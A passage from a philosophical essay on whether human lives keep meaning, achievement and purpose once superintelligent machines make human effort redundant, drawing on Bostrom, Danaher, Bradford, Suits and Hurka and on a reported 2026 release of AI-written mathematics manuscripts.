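Parenting is a harder case because a runner who turns down the robots affects mainly herself, while a parent who turns down an AI nanny also affects her child. Arena Magazine describes such a nanny as more responsive than any parent and "flawed in all the right ways". If Marta wants only what is best for her child, it seems she should hand the child over to the nanny. If she refuses, everything she does herself, which Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting", causes the child some harm for the sake of her own sense of purpose.

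Bostrom thinks parents might still have a role. He asks Bi to imagine that a robot indistinguishable from a parent replaces that parent and nobody notices. He thinks something of value might still be lost, because people care about the truth of their relationships and about the particular person they have them with. This seems right about Marta and a ten-year-old who already loves her. It helps less with a couple deciding who should raise their newborn, because Bostrom's argument is about the value of continuing an existing relationship, and theirs with the baby has hardly begun. They would need a further claim, such as that it is good for children to grow up with their own parents even if somebody else would do the work better. If so, the nanny isn't better in every respect, because it can't provide this good.

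### Whether a better alternative makes an activity pointless

The argument that deep redundancy would make human activity pointless can be set out as follows:

1. People do nearly everything they do in order to bring about some result.
2. In a post-instrumental world, a machine could bring about nearly any of these results better, and at no cost.
3. An activity is pointless if something else could produce its result better.
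4. So in a post-instrumental world, nearly everything people do would be pointless.

The first premise is roughly true, as long as people can have other motives too. The second is close to a definition of the post-instrumental condition, and the third is the weakest.

People who have coped with the existence of someone better at their job can't assume that they would cope equally well with deep redundancy, in which no human effort is needed. Nobody thinks a local surgeon's work is pointless because better surgeons exist. But those surgeons have full waiting lists, and the local surgeon's patients would go untreated without him, so his case doesn't test whether work would still have a point if nobody needed to do it. If a superintelligence could operate on everyone at once, a human surgeon who insisted on operating would only give his patient a worse result.

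A fairer test is a case where someone reasonably declines a better alternative. For example, a woman might sing in an amateur choir though she owns recordings of far better ones, or a man might walk his grandmother to church though a taxi would be quicker. Neither activity is pointless. The third premise is wrong in both cases because it depends on the result being the only point of the activity.

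People can value an activity for its result, for the doing of it, or for who does it. The treatment of Marta's father's cancer is valuable almost entirely for its result, and he has no reason to wish that a human doctor had spent a year working on it. Singing is valuable largely for the doing, since a singer wants to sing and not just to have music. When Marta visits her father in hospital, the visit is valuable because she is the one who comes, and a more entertaining visitor would not be an improvement. Many activities have all three kinds of value. When Marta cooks dinner for her friends, the meal feeds them, she may enjoy making it, and they may be touched that she took the trouble. If a machine could cook better, her friends would no longer need her to feed them, but the other two kinds of value would remain.

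How much would survive in practice is uncertain, and nobody can test it yet. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom finds that many activities people consider valuable in themselves have a large practical component, and lose their appeal when the person's help makes no difference. Marta might sincerely believe that she gardens because she loves it, but lose interest once perfect vegetables appear in her kitchen every morning.

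The third premise also fails to distinguish what a machine could do from what it does. If Marta bakes bread and the machine doesn't, she has fed her family, although they would have eaten just as well without her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar point about an argument for nihilism, the view that nobody's life has meaning. The argument is that the universe already contains infinite value, so nobody can add to the total and nothing anyone does matters. One reply is that a person can gain meaning by being the source of something valuable, even if the total stays the same. This reply would help Marta, but perhaps not much. Suppose she pulls a drowning man out of a lake while a lifeguard, who could have done it faster, stands back so that she can have the experience. She is the source of the rescue, but most people would hesitate to congratulate her as they would if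 the lifeguard had been away.

### Bostrom's answers in *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom is optimistic about life after deep redundancy, though he told Clearer Thinking that his book isn't trying to sell utopia. He says that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want such a world, but he sets this aside to ask what good things that world could contain. The Independent reports that he proposes "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and purposes that arise from social and cultural ties.

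He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. Pleasure might turn out to be the most important good, and those who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures advanced technology would offer. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* treats this as a limit on how badly things could go, because people who found nothing else to do could still live in bliss. The technology could also make them feel that their lives were deeply meaningful. The remaining worry is that this feeling would be mistaken, which will trouble people who think meaning is objective more than those who think it is subjective.

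Pleasure can also come with what Bostrom calls experience texture. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, and he notes that some traditional ideas of heaven consist of this. With enhanced minds, they might appreciate works of art that nobody can now imagine. Bostrom is unsure whether such experiences would run out over a very long life, but he points out that some enjoyments renew themselves, so a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

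So far the people in this utopia only contemplate things. Bostrom adds activity, since it may be good in itself that people dance, talk or explore. An activity usually needs a goal, and people can adopt artificial purposes, which are goals chosen to rule out shortcuts. Golfers do this when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Agatonović (2025) observes that work has traditionally been a means of human self-realisation. This may be a reason to doubt that chosen activities could fully replace necessary ones. For example, someone who has to finish a job in bad weather may develop patience that she wouldn't develop in a pastime she can drop at any moment.

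Purposes that come from other people seem less artificial. Suppose Anna wants her friend Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna herself to sing at his birthday party. Anna now has a real purpose that she can't achieve by sending a machine with a better voice. Bostrom admits that simple cases like this are a bit hokey, but thinks subtler versions are common. A community that wants to keep up a tradition usually wants its members to take part, and wouldn't count the tradition as continued if robots performed the rituals. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a couple who might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written their wedding speech, even if it was very good.

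Astral Codex Ten finds some of these purposes gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, to give the climber someone to save from sadness. The pledge seems different from Ben's wish, because Ben would want Anna to sing whether or not she needed something to do. But in a plastic world, Ben could take a pill and stop minding whether she sang. If Anna only wants him to be content, the pill works better than her song, and her purpose disappears as the runner's did. If she wants him to have what he actually wants, she still has to sing. So such purposes last only as long as people choose to keep their wants rather than edit them. It isn't so strange to hope they will, since a mother who is sad that her son never phones wants him to phone, not a cure for her sadness.

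A more serious difficulty is that people may come to want less from each other. A friend of Greenberg's told him she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she couldn't say the same of all her friends. Bostrom accepts that better artificial companions would remove one way people are useful to each other. He is not sure that a generation brought up with such companions would be wrong to prefer them. He expects some demand for humans as such to remain, for example as priests, prostitutes and politicians. If he is right about relationships and traditions, people would still have purposes, but how many they had would depend on tastes that technology is already changing.

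Bostrom also suggests that a world without urgent problems would reveal what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. Pain and injustice now hide these values, as the sun hides the stars during the day, and he thinks it would make sense to care more about them once those problems were gone. A sceptic could say that the quiet values would matter no more than they do now, and that people with nothing important to do would simply treat trivial things as important. Bostrom could answer that tending a great-grandmother's grave is already worth doing, and that people today neglect it mostly because they are busy. This is plausible about the grave, but it doesn't show that there are enough quiet values to fill a life.

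### What theories of meaning imply

A person can have things to do without having a meaningful life, as the man with 3,732 hairs shows. Bostrom approaches the question through Metz's theory. As Hammerton presents it, the theory requires a person to direct her life towards what is good and thereby add something of value to the world. Nobody can meet this requirement if machines make all human effort redundant, so on this theory lives in deep utopia lack something crucial to meaning. Bostrom replies that people could still be virtuous, and love and appreciate the good things around them, with better opportunities to do so than people have now. He asks why that shouldn't be enough.

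To support the reply, Hammerton develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which he says combines familiar elements in a somewhat original way. The purpose has to take in a large part of a person's life and come from something beyond her everyday concerns. The theory doesn't require her to produce anything good, and she can have a meaningful life in other ways, including by loving and appreciating the good virtuously.

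Love can plausibly keep its meaning when it no longer involves helping anyone. An old man in a nursing home who can't do anything more for his grandchildren may love them as much as ever, and few people would call his love meaningless. But he has probably spent decades doing things for his family, and some of his love's significance may come from what he did. It's harder to judge the love of someone who never had a chance to help the people they love.

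Bostrom's theory also has to exclude some kinds of devotion. The writer Calum Chace, reviewing the book, describes the case of Peer, who has made hundreds of thousands of chair legs and still isn't bored. Chace says Peer's life is profoundly boring and lacks meaning. People who could edit their own minds could give themselves Peer's enthusiasm, so it matters that Bostrom speaks of loving the *good* and not just of loving something. Someone who thinks meaning is subjective will see less wrong with Peer's life.

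The table shows what the main theories imply. The verdicts on Metz's and Bostrom's theories come from Hammerton's review, and the others are inferences from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's descriptions of the theories.

| Theory | What gives a life meaning | What follows for a post-instrumental life |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | Achieving or engaging with what one most cares about | Meaning survives for people who care about things they can still do. Others could change what they care about. |
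| Wolf's hybrid theory | Engaging with worthwhile projects that one also cares about | Meaning survives if friendship, art and understanding remain worthwhile when nobody depends on them. |
| Consequentialism | Making lives better | Most meaning disappears, because things would go as well without the person. |
| Metz's theory | Orientation towards the good that actually produces value | A crucial ingredient disappears. |
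| Virtue theories | Living virtuously | Meaning partly survives. People can still be kind or grateful, but they have few occasions for courage. |
| Narrative theories | A good life story, such as growth through hardship | Meaning is at risk, because there is less hardship to grow through. |
| God-centred theories | Fulfilling a purpose God has assigned | Meaning survives if the purpose calls for a person's own worship or obedience. |
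| Theories that allow passive sources | Being loved, or resting, as well as acting | Some meaning survives whatever machines can do. |
| Bostrom's theory | An encompassing purpose from beyond everyday concerns | Meaning can survive through loving and appreciating the good. |

The verdict on Metz's theory may be too harsh, because it assumes that human effort is entirely redundant. Bostrom's own account of social ties contradicts this. When Anna sings for Ben, she gives him something that nobody else could, and that looks like producing value. If so, lives in deep utopia could meet Metz's requirement to some extent, though only through small things such as a birthday party. This will be little consolation to someone who thinks a great deal of meaning requires curing diseases or ending an injustice. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, most people don't do such things now.

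### Weighing lost meaning against gained pleasure

Bostrom's other reason for optimism is that life in deep utopia could be rich enough in pleasure and beauty to make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how different kinds of value combine into the overall value of a life, which we would need to know to judge whether pleasure and beauty would compensate for the lost meaning. Hammerton also notes that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows for a highly meaningful life in utopia, and doesn't defend that theory systematically against its rivals.

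Hammerton suggests that Bostrom might answer that he never intended to go into technical value theory. This fits Bostrom's remarks to Clearer Thinking, where he describes the book as an experience meant to help readers think and hopes that people who one day have to choose a future will read it first. A review quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* makes a similar complaint to Hammerton's, that the book surveys all the possible answers when the harder task is to make specific predictions. A book can reasonably leave a question open, but anyone who uses it to argue for building such a world has to answer Hammerton's criticism.

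A reply would first need to establish whether pleasure can compensate for lost meaning without limit. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a life's overall value is a weighted average of its meaning and its pleasure, where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on meaning. A person today scores 6 for meaning and 5 for pleasure. In deep utopia she scores 2 for meaning and 50 for pleasure. Her life there is better overall whenever *w* is below about 0.92, so utopia is better on almost any weighting. Now suppose pleasure above 10 adds nothing to the value of a life. Utopia is then better only if *w* is below about 0.56, and people who care somewhat more about meaning than about pleasure should prefer the present. If no amount of pleasure can make up for a serious loss of meaning, averaging is the wrong method.

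The numbers also show that Bostrom doesn't need a complete theory of value. He could leave the exact weights open if he could defend the claim that more pleasure keeps adding value even at large amounts. He could also appeal to the present lives of people who have little of either good. Someone who spends her days in severe pain, doing work she finds pointless, would gain from deep utopia on almost any weighting, though a contented research scientist might not.

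It is not clear who could settle the weights. People alive now have never experienced the pleasures Bostrom describes, so they may undervalue them, as he suspects. People who had lived with those pleasures for a century would know them firsthand, but the same technology would have altered their minds. If they said they didn't miss being needed, that might be because being needed was never so important, or because they had lost the ability to see why it was.

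## When little is left for people to achieve or discover

People could lose the chance to achieve or discover particular things, one field at a time, long before machines make all human effort unnecessary (deep redundancy), and even if machines never do. Unlike losing a job, this can also happen to people who pursue a field without pay. A retired astronomer can still look for comets from her garden, but she can't discover one if an automatic survey has already recorded every comet bright enough for her telescope.

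### Danaher's severance argument

John Danaher thinks people would be better off without jobs, but he worries about what happens when machines take over much else. He made the case in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), and Hauskeller's *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life* (2017) sets it out and criticises it. Danaher assumes, roughly, that a person's life is meaningful to the extent that she brings about objectively good things. If machines become far better than people at curing diseases and making discoveries, he argues, people will mostly stop doing these things and enjoy the results as spectators. They will be healthier but will have lost the link "between what we do and what happens in the world".

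This argument requires only that people stop doing an activity, not the doubtful premise that the activity becomes pointless once a machine could do it better. In many fields, others will make them stop. Patients won't accept a surgeon who operates less well than a machine, even though Marta's family may put up with her bread.

Danaher expected machines to displace people first in the pursuit of truth and goodness. Scientists already depended on algorithms to make sense of large data sets, and he thought people were becoming irrelevant to discovery. Machines might also work out the fairest way to distribute resources, or organise organ donation. Art, games and hobbies looked safer to him, since it was less clear that machines produced better outcomes there, but he thought a life limited to them would be impoverished. In 2017 he proposed that people merge with the technology, for example through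 brain implants, so that they would again produce the results themselves. In his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he was no longer sure that this was practical or even very utopian, and he made a case for games instead.

Hauskeller and Astral Codex Ten both point out that few people solve humanity's great problems even now. But Danaher's argument also applies to small contributions. A woman who repairs her neighbours' boilers does something good every week, and a machine could take over that work too.

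Hauskeller's better objection is that a person doesn't have to bring about something good for it to add meaning to her life. Being able to read a wonderful book that somebody else wrote can make her life more meaningful, and Hauskeller sees no reason why machines' achievements should be different. If he is right, the gains and losses fall mostly on different people. Almost everyone who understands evolution learned about it from somebody else, so most people would lose little if machines made the next discovery of that kind, and they might gain a lot. But the person who would otherwise have made the discovery would lose something that she couldn't get back by reading about it.

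### What makes something an achievement

Two people can bring about the same good result and deserve very different amounts of credit. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford explains this by distinguishing a process from its product. On her account, something is an achievement if the process is difficult and competently causes the product. Tying one's shoelaces doesn't qualify, because most adults find it easy. A chemist who discovers a drug by accidentally knocking over a flask doesn't qualify either, because she didn't know what she was doing. The product needn't be useful, so reaching the summit of a mountain is an achievement for climbers even if it benefits nobody.

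An achievement also seems greater if its product is valuable, if the person gave up a lot for it, and if she took it on voluntarily.

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI opens "achievement gaps" in the workplace. They present these as the inverse of responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to praise when a machine recognises a rare disease, just as there may be nobody to blame when a self-driving car kills someone.

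Suppose Helena was the best diagnostician at the hospital in Marta's town, some years before the system ran everything. When a man came in with a rash, a fever and a sore knee, she would ask about his travels, pets and grandmother's illnesses until she had an answer. Then the hospital bought a machine that usually produces a diagnosis before the patient sits down, and Helena's job became confirming it.

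The doctor's work has become easy. She could make it difficult again by diagnosing each patient herself before she looks at the machine's diagnosis, but she has forty patients waiting, and her diagnosis would matter only when it differed from the machine's.

The doctor also no longer makes the diagnosis. Her signature starts the treatment, but only as a procedural step. She can still achieve something by catching the machine's mistakes, but her patients may not be better off for it. Suppose she signs 5,000 diagnoses a year and the machine gets five wrong. She catches two of those errors but also overrules the machine ten times when it was right. Overall, her patients would have done better without her review.

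More patients get the right diagnosis, so the product is at least as valuable as before, and Helena, who cares about her patients, is mostly glad. Danaher and Nyholm's complaint can therefore hold even when everything goes very well for the people the work is supposed to serve.

Helena gave twelve years to her training, and nothing can undo that achievement now. A student who starts today will give up less and have less to be proud of at the end. Whether Helena acts voluntarily depends on the hospital. If it disciplines doctors who overrule the machine, she hardly has a choice even about signing.

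So Helena has an achievement gap. It becomes what Nyholm and Rüther call a meaningfulness gap only if she has nothing equally meaningful to do instead. She might use the time she saves to be with frightened patients, which few people would call an achievement but many would find just as meaningful. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* accepts Danaher's diagnosis of an achievement gap but argues that a whole life without wage work can still be sufficiently meaningful in other ways.

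### Whether new achievements replace the old ones

In an earlier paper, *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter argued that Danaher and Nyholm's thesis is ambiguous. It could mean that automation may open some achievement gaps (the weak version) or that it may leave people with fewer possibilities for achievement overall (the strong version). Helena's case supports the weak version but not the strong one, because other people may have gained what she lost, or she may have gained something else.

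Achievement can spread to more people. The engineers who built the diagnostic machine did something very difficult, and so did the doctors who supplied and corrected its examples, so credit that once went to Helena may now belong to hundreds of people. New achievements can also replace old ones. With the machine's help, Helena might find out why a disease keeps returning to three nearby villages, which she never had the time or data to do before.

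These are good reasons to doubt the strong thesis about present workplaces, but much weaker reasons to doubt it about a superintelligence. A team can build the first such system only once, and later systems might design their own successors. People can only swap to a new task if there is one, and the tasks left over would mostly be things like singing at a friend's birthday party, which may be valuable but which even a good singer wouldn't usually call an achievement.

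Scripter also argues that people who become subservient to AI have an autonomy gap rather than an achievement gap. This seems right, because either gap can exist without the other. Suppose a machine orders Helena to perform a fourteen-hour operation by a method she would not have chosen, and she does it brilliantly. She has achieved a great deal but had almost no say. Now suppose the hospital lets her overrule the machine whenever she likes, but she never finds a good reason to. She keeps all her authority but achieves very little. A law that gave doctors the final decision would help with the autonomy gap but not the achievement gap.

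### Discovery as a scarce resource

Helena could go on diagnosing patients for practice, and each diagnosis would be new to her and to the patient. But only one person or group can be the first to make a discovery. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) describes having fits of dread about once a week since the release of ChatGPT, at the thought that everyone may some day lose their job. Part of his fear is about discovery, which he calls "a scarce resource". He draws on the history of polar exploration and suspects that we are living in a similar "twilight age" for the exploration of ideas.

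Places to discover can run out. There was only one South Pole, and once Roald Amundsen's party had reached it in December 1911, Robert Scott's could only come second. Mathematics contains infinitely many truths, so machines can't discover them all, but people care about relatively few of them. A machine that works much faster than people can keep finding those first, which is about as bad for someone who hopes to make a discovery as having none left to make.

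The mathematician Terence Tao thinks something like this has begun. In a September 2026 comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort "to flatten it", and the original project then never reaches its full potential. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.

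Some people don't mind when a machine solves a problem they couldn't. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried and failed to solve the same problem, about distances, as saying he was impressed. Most mathematicians want to find answers as well as know them, so a machine that solves a problem gives them the answer but takes away the chance to find it first.

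### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

The largest test of these arguments so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, while a person can easily spend years on one such problem.

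Nobody yet knows how many of the manuscripts are correct. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results in late November came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have to check the other proofs by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also undermined the two that depended on it. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. When the manuscripts were released, nobody had independently confirmed the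 best-known claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

A successful computer check doesn't settle everything either. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, with accompanying Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. In late October the company claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, replies in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of that prize problem explicitly excludes the kind of existence OpenAI proved. Someone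 had to understand the problem to notice this.

Mathematicians reacted very differently to the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that day began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague saw one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it straight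 in the bin.

If the colleague's problem really has been solved, he can no longer be the first to solve it, and for now he has no explanation to enjoy instead. Hauskeller's consolation, that people can find meaning in what others produce, only helps if they can appreciate what is produced.

The release also bears on Scripter's two kinds of replacement. Some achievement has clearly spread, since OpenAI's engineers built the model and its proofs use other people's ideas, though not always with credit. Scientific American reports that experts traced two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI batch, from August, to recent work that the paper had not properly cited. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.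 Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, the mathematician behind the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had also been working on the Navier–Stokes problem. They allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. An achievement that spreads to someone without credit may still be hers in Bradford's sense, but it won't bring her recognition.

Tao hopes people will swap technical work for creative work. He foresees "big mathematics", large collaborations in which, as Willison relates, people take the creative parts and AI does most of the technical drudgery. The Decoder adds that he expects people to go on deciding which results matter and what research should aim at. That job would be demanding and worthwhile, but it isn't clear how long people would keep it. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the manuscripts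 were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI already does some of the work of asking good questions, which is as creative as anything in mathematics.

One manuscript also shows how quickly one machine's discovery can supersede another's. It claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies that there are none above 1/2, so if the proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge released in November holds, it superseded the manuscript's result in less than two months.

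### Whether rediscovery or understanding keeps its value

A person can prove a theorem that a machine has already proved. On Bradford's account, this is as much of an achievement as proving it first, because neither the difficulty of the proof nor the person's competence depends on what anyone else has done. Srinivasa Ramanujan, working mostly alone in India, rediscovered many results that European mathematicians had proved before him, and people don't admire him any less for that.

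But Ramanujan didn't know that others had found his results first. Suppose a mathematician in Marta's world spends four years proving a theorem when she could read the system's proof this afternoon. Her proof is a great achievement, but it adds nothing to what anyone else can know, and for four years she has to avoid looking at an answer she badly wants. Her research has become something like a game. Someone who loves mathematics for the struggle may not mind, but it will matter a great deal to someone who struggled in order to add to human knowledge.

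Understanding survives better than discovery. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always just its residue. He therefore thinks his colleagues are mourning the wrong thing. If he is right, a machine can't use up what matters most, since a theorem that one person understands is still there for everyone else to understand. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is more than two thousand years old, and it still delights students who see it for the first time.

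Mathematicians cared about the difference before AI threatened them, which suggests that Collas isn't just talking himself into wanting what he can still have. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, many of their colleagues were disappointed, because the proof worked through a huge number of cases and gave little idea of why the theorem was true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an extreme version of this. In 2026 Alpöge announced that, with Claude's help, he had found a construction in 668 dimensions that mathematicians believed possible but nobody had managed to produce. He posted it online as 24,000 plus and minus signs. A computer can check them, but reading them wouldn't teach anyone why the construction exists.

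But Collas is probably too quick to call theorems a residue. Mathematicians have competed hard to be first and have named theorems after the winners. They valued the discovery itself, at least in part, and people would lose that if they were left with only the understanding.

People may also find it harder to understand what has been discovered. Some proofs may be too long for anyone to follow. OpenAI's Yang–Mills manuscript has 1,147 pages, and a superintelligence could presumably write much longer ones. Understanding also takes time, and until now universities have paid people to understand things largely because they might then discover something. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, which may help for a while.

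The difference between understanding and achievement is clearest in the opposite case, where a superintelligence is a superb teacher. It could turn its 1,000-page proof into an explanation that Marta easily grasps in an afternoon. She would then understand more mathematics than any professor alive today. But by Bradford's standard she would have achieved very little, because a better teacher makes learning less difficult.

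## Whether games and virtual worlds can supply new purposes

Someone who tries to prove a theorem herself when she could read a superintelligent system's proof has what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose. She chooses the harder route because she wants the difficulty, as a golfer does. Some philosophers think people could live well with such purposes after machines had taken over everything else. Whether they are right depends on what a game is and why winning one would be worth anything.

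### What makes something a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games share no feature that could define them. The New Statesman (2019) illustrates his view with an example: Tetris resembles football in one way, and football resembles Scrabble in another. Bernard Suits (1973) nevertheless proposed a definition in *The Elements of Sport*.

According to Suits, every game has a goal that someone could describe and reach without playing. In golf, the goal is for a ball to be in a hole in the ground. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. Reaching it isn't the same as winning. A boxer could keep his opponent down for a count of ten by shooting him, but he wouldn't have won the match.

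The rules of a game forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer, for example, has to hit the ball into the hole with clubs instead of carrying it there. But the rules mustn't forbid so much that the goal becomes impossible to reach. Suits imagines a race in which the runners may not leave the track and the finishing line is somewhere else.

The player also has to accept the rules because she wants the activity they make possible. Thomas Hurka, who wrote *Games and the Good* with John Tasioulas, gives the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. His method is inefficient, but he isn't playing a game, since he would buy the machine if he could. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but doesn't want to. Suits shortens his definition of playing a game to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

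Suits makes the same point with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert. Someone has mistaken him for a competitor in a race, and he is annoyed that a rule forbids him to go through B, which is the quickest way. He asks Jones, who is in the race, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he doesn't care about being at C. He wants to get there without going through B, and before Robinson does.

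The definition explains why games could survive deep redundancy. A machine can put Marta's ball in the hole, but she wants to get it there herself with a club. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits concluded that games were what people would have left. The book's hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer and defends his choice as he starves. He describes a future in which machines read people's minds and grant their wishes. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) explains, someone there who needs a house only has to think about it. Some people would make games of their ancestors' jobs. One builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill than wishing for them. Marta could likewise make a game of designing bridges, forbidding herself the system's help and any material an engineer couldn't have bought when she was a student.

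### Whether a better machine spoils the game

Chess and Go are a partial precedent, since people kept playing both games after computers beat top players. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, and the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. Chess became more popular around 2020, when a television drama about a chess player came out and many people took up the game online. The best players are probably also better than they used to be, because they train with programs stronger than any human teacher. Go professionals now play some opening moves that their own teachers would have called mistakes.

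Some players enjoy the machines' new ideas, while others complain that they have to memorise long sequences of computer analysis before they can think for themselves. Lee retired a few years after his defeat, partly because of it. But most players seem not to mind that a program could beat them, so long as their opponent isn't secretly using one. Suits's definition explains the difference, because an opponent who copies a program's moves has taken the efficient route that the rules forbid and is therefore no longer playing the game.

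This is good evidence that a game can survive a machine that plays it better. It is weaker evidence about the rest of life, because nobody ever needed the result of a chess game the way Marta's town needed a bridge. Chess players are also needed elsewhere in their lives. A dentist who plays on Thursday evenings gets a break from being needed, and she might enjoy chess less if she had nothing to take a break from. Professionals also win money and titles, so their games aren't entirely artificial. And the number of people who play doesn't show how much meaning they get from it.

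The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* compares Bostrom's artificial purposes to the sense of purpose that some people find in video games. In Astral Codex Ten's example, utopians could enjoy climbing Everest as much as people do now, even though a machine could teleport them to the top. Mountaineers already choose to climb when they could take a helicopter, so an easier way up needn't ruin the climb.

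A mountaineer who gets into trouble near a summit today may be too high for a helicopter to reach, and he can't get down just by wanting to stop. In utopia, he could still climb, but he could end his trouble at any moment by asking. He would have to keep choosing the obstacle throughout the climb, even when he was cold and frightened. That sort of resolve gives way easily, as anyone who has looked up the answer to a crossword clue knows. One remedy would be for the machine to refuse to rescue him, though whether it should is a separate question.

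### What difficulty is worth

Suits thought playing games was the supreme good. Hurka rejects this, but he thinks excellence in a good game is valuable in itself, apart from any pleasure it gives. Like Bradford, he ties achievement to difficulty, so starting a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. A good game makes its goal hard to reach, so doing well at it has some of the value of any other achievement. The rules of rock, paper, scissors forbid the easiest way to win, which is waiting to see what the other person throws, but the game still isn't hard, so winning it is worth very little.

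Hurka offers a deliberately artificial model of why difficulty matters. Suppose someone achieves seven unrelated goals, each worth one unit of value, for a total of seven. Someone else also achieves seven goals, but hers form a hierarchy. Four small goals are the means to two larger ones, and these two are the means to a final one. Each goal is worth one unit, plus one for every goal that she achieved as a means to it:

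- The four small goals are worth 1 each, or 4 together.
- The two middle goals are worth 3 each, or 6 together.
- The final goal is worth 7.

Marta's total is 17. Adding steps to a project, or making them depend more on one another, creates more places to fail and requires more skill. The final goal doesn't have to be useful, so her bridge would still count for seven units if nobody crossed it, as long as it stood up.

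Hurka adds that loving something for the property that makes it good is also good. If difficulty is good, then so is enjoying an activity because it is difficult. A golfer who plays purely for money gets the value of doing something hard, while an amateur who plays equally well and loves the challenge also gets the value of enjoying the difficulty.

One objection is that some kinds of difficulty seem to add no value to an achievement. Typing a novel in boxing gloves makes the job much harder, but few people would admire the novel more for it. Hurka can reply that, in his model, difficulty adds value when it comes from complicated plans and varied skills, not from mere nuisance. He admits that the model doesn't cover brute strength well, and he leaves open why people honour weightlifters but not the winners of pie-eating contests.

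Hurka also accepts a limit on the value of games. If one person frees a nation from oppression and another wins a top chess tournament, and the tasks are equally complex and difficult, he thinks we should admire the liberator more, as we admire Nelson Mandela more than Kasparov. The liberation has good consequences, but Hurka thinks it is also a better thing to have done. He cites Derek Parfit's example of someone who devotes his life to saving Venice. If the city survives after his death because of his efforts, that seems to make what he did with his life better than if it had sunk.

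In a world of perfect machines, Helena could play medicine as a game, doing everything a diagnostician does on cases the machine had already solved. She would exercise as much skill as before, but she would cure nobody who would otherwise have stayed ill. According to Hurka, games could therefore close only part of her achievement gap, by restoring the difficulty of her work. He still thinks such a world might be better on the whole than ours. He compares it to G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, and that although such compassion is good, its value is not a reason to keep people in pain.

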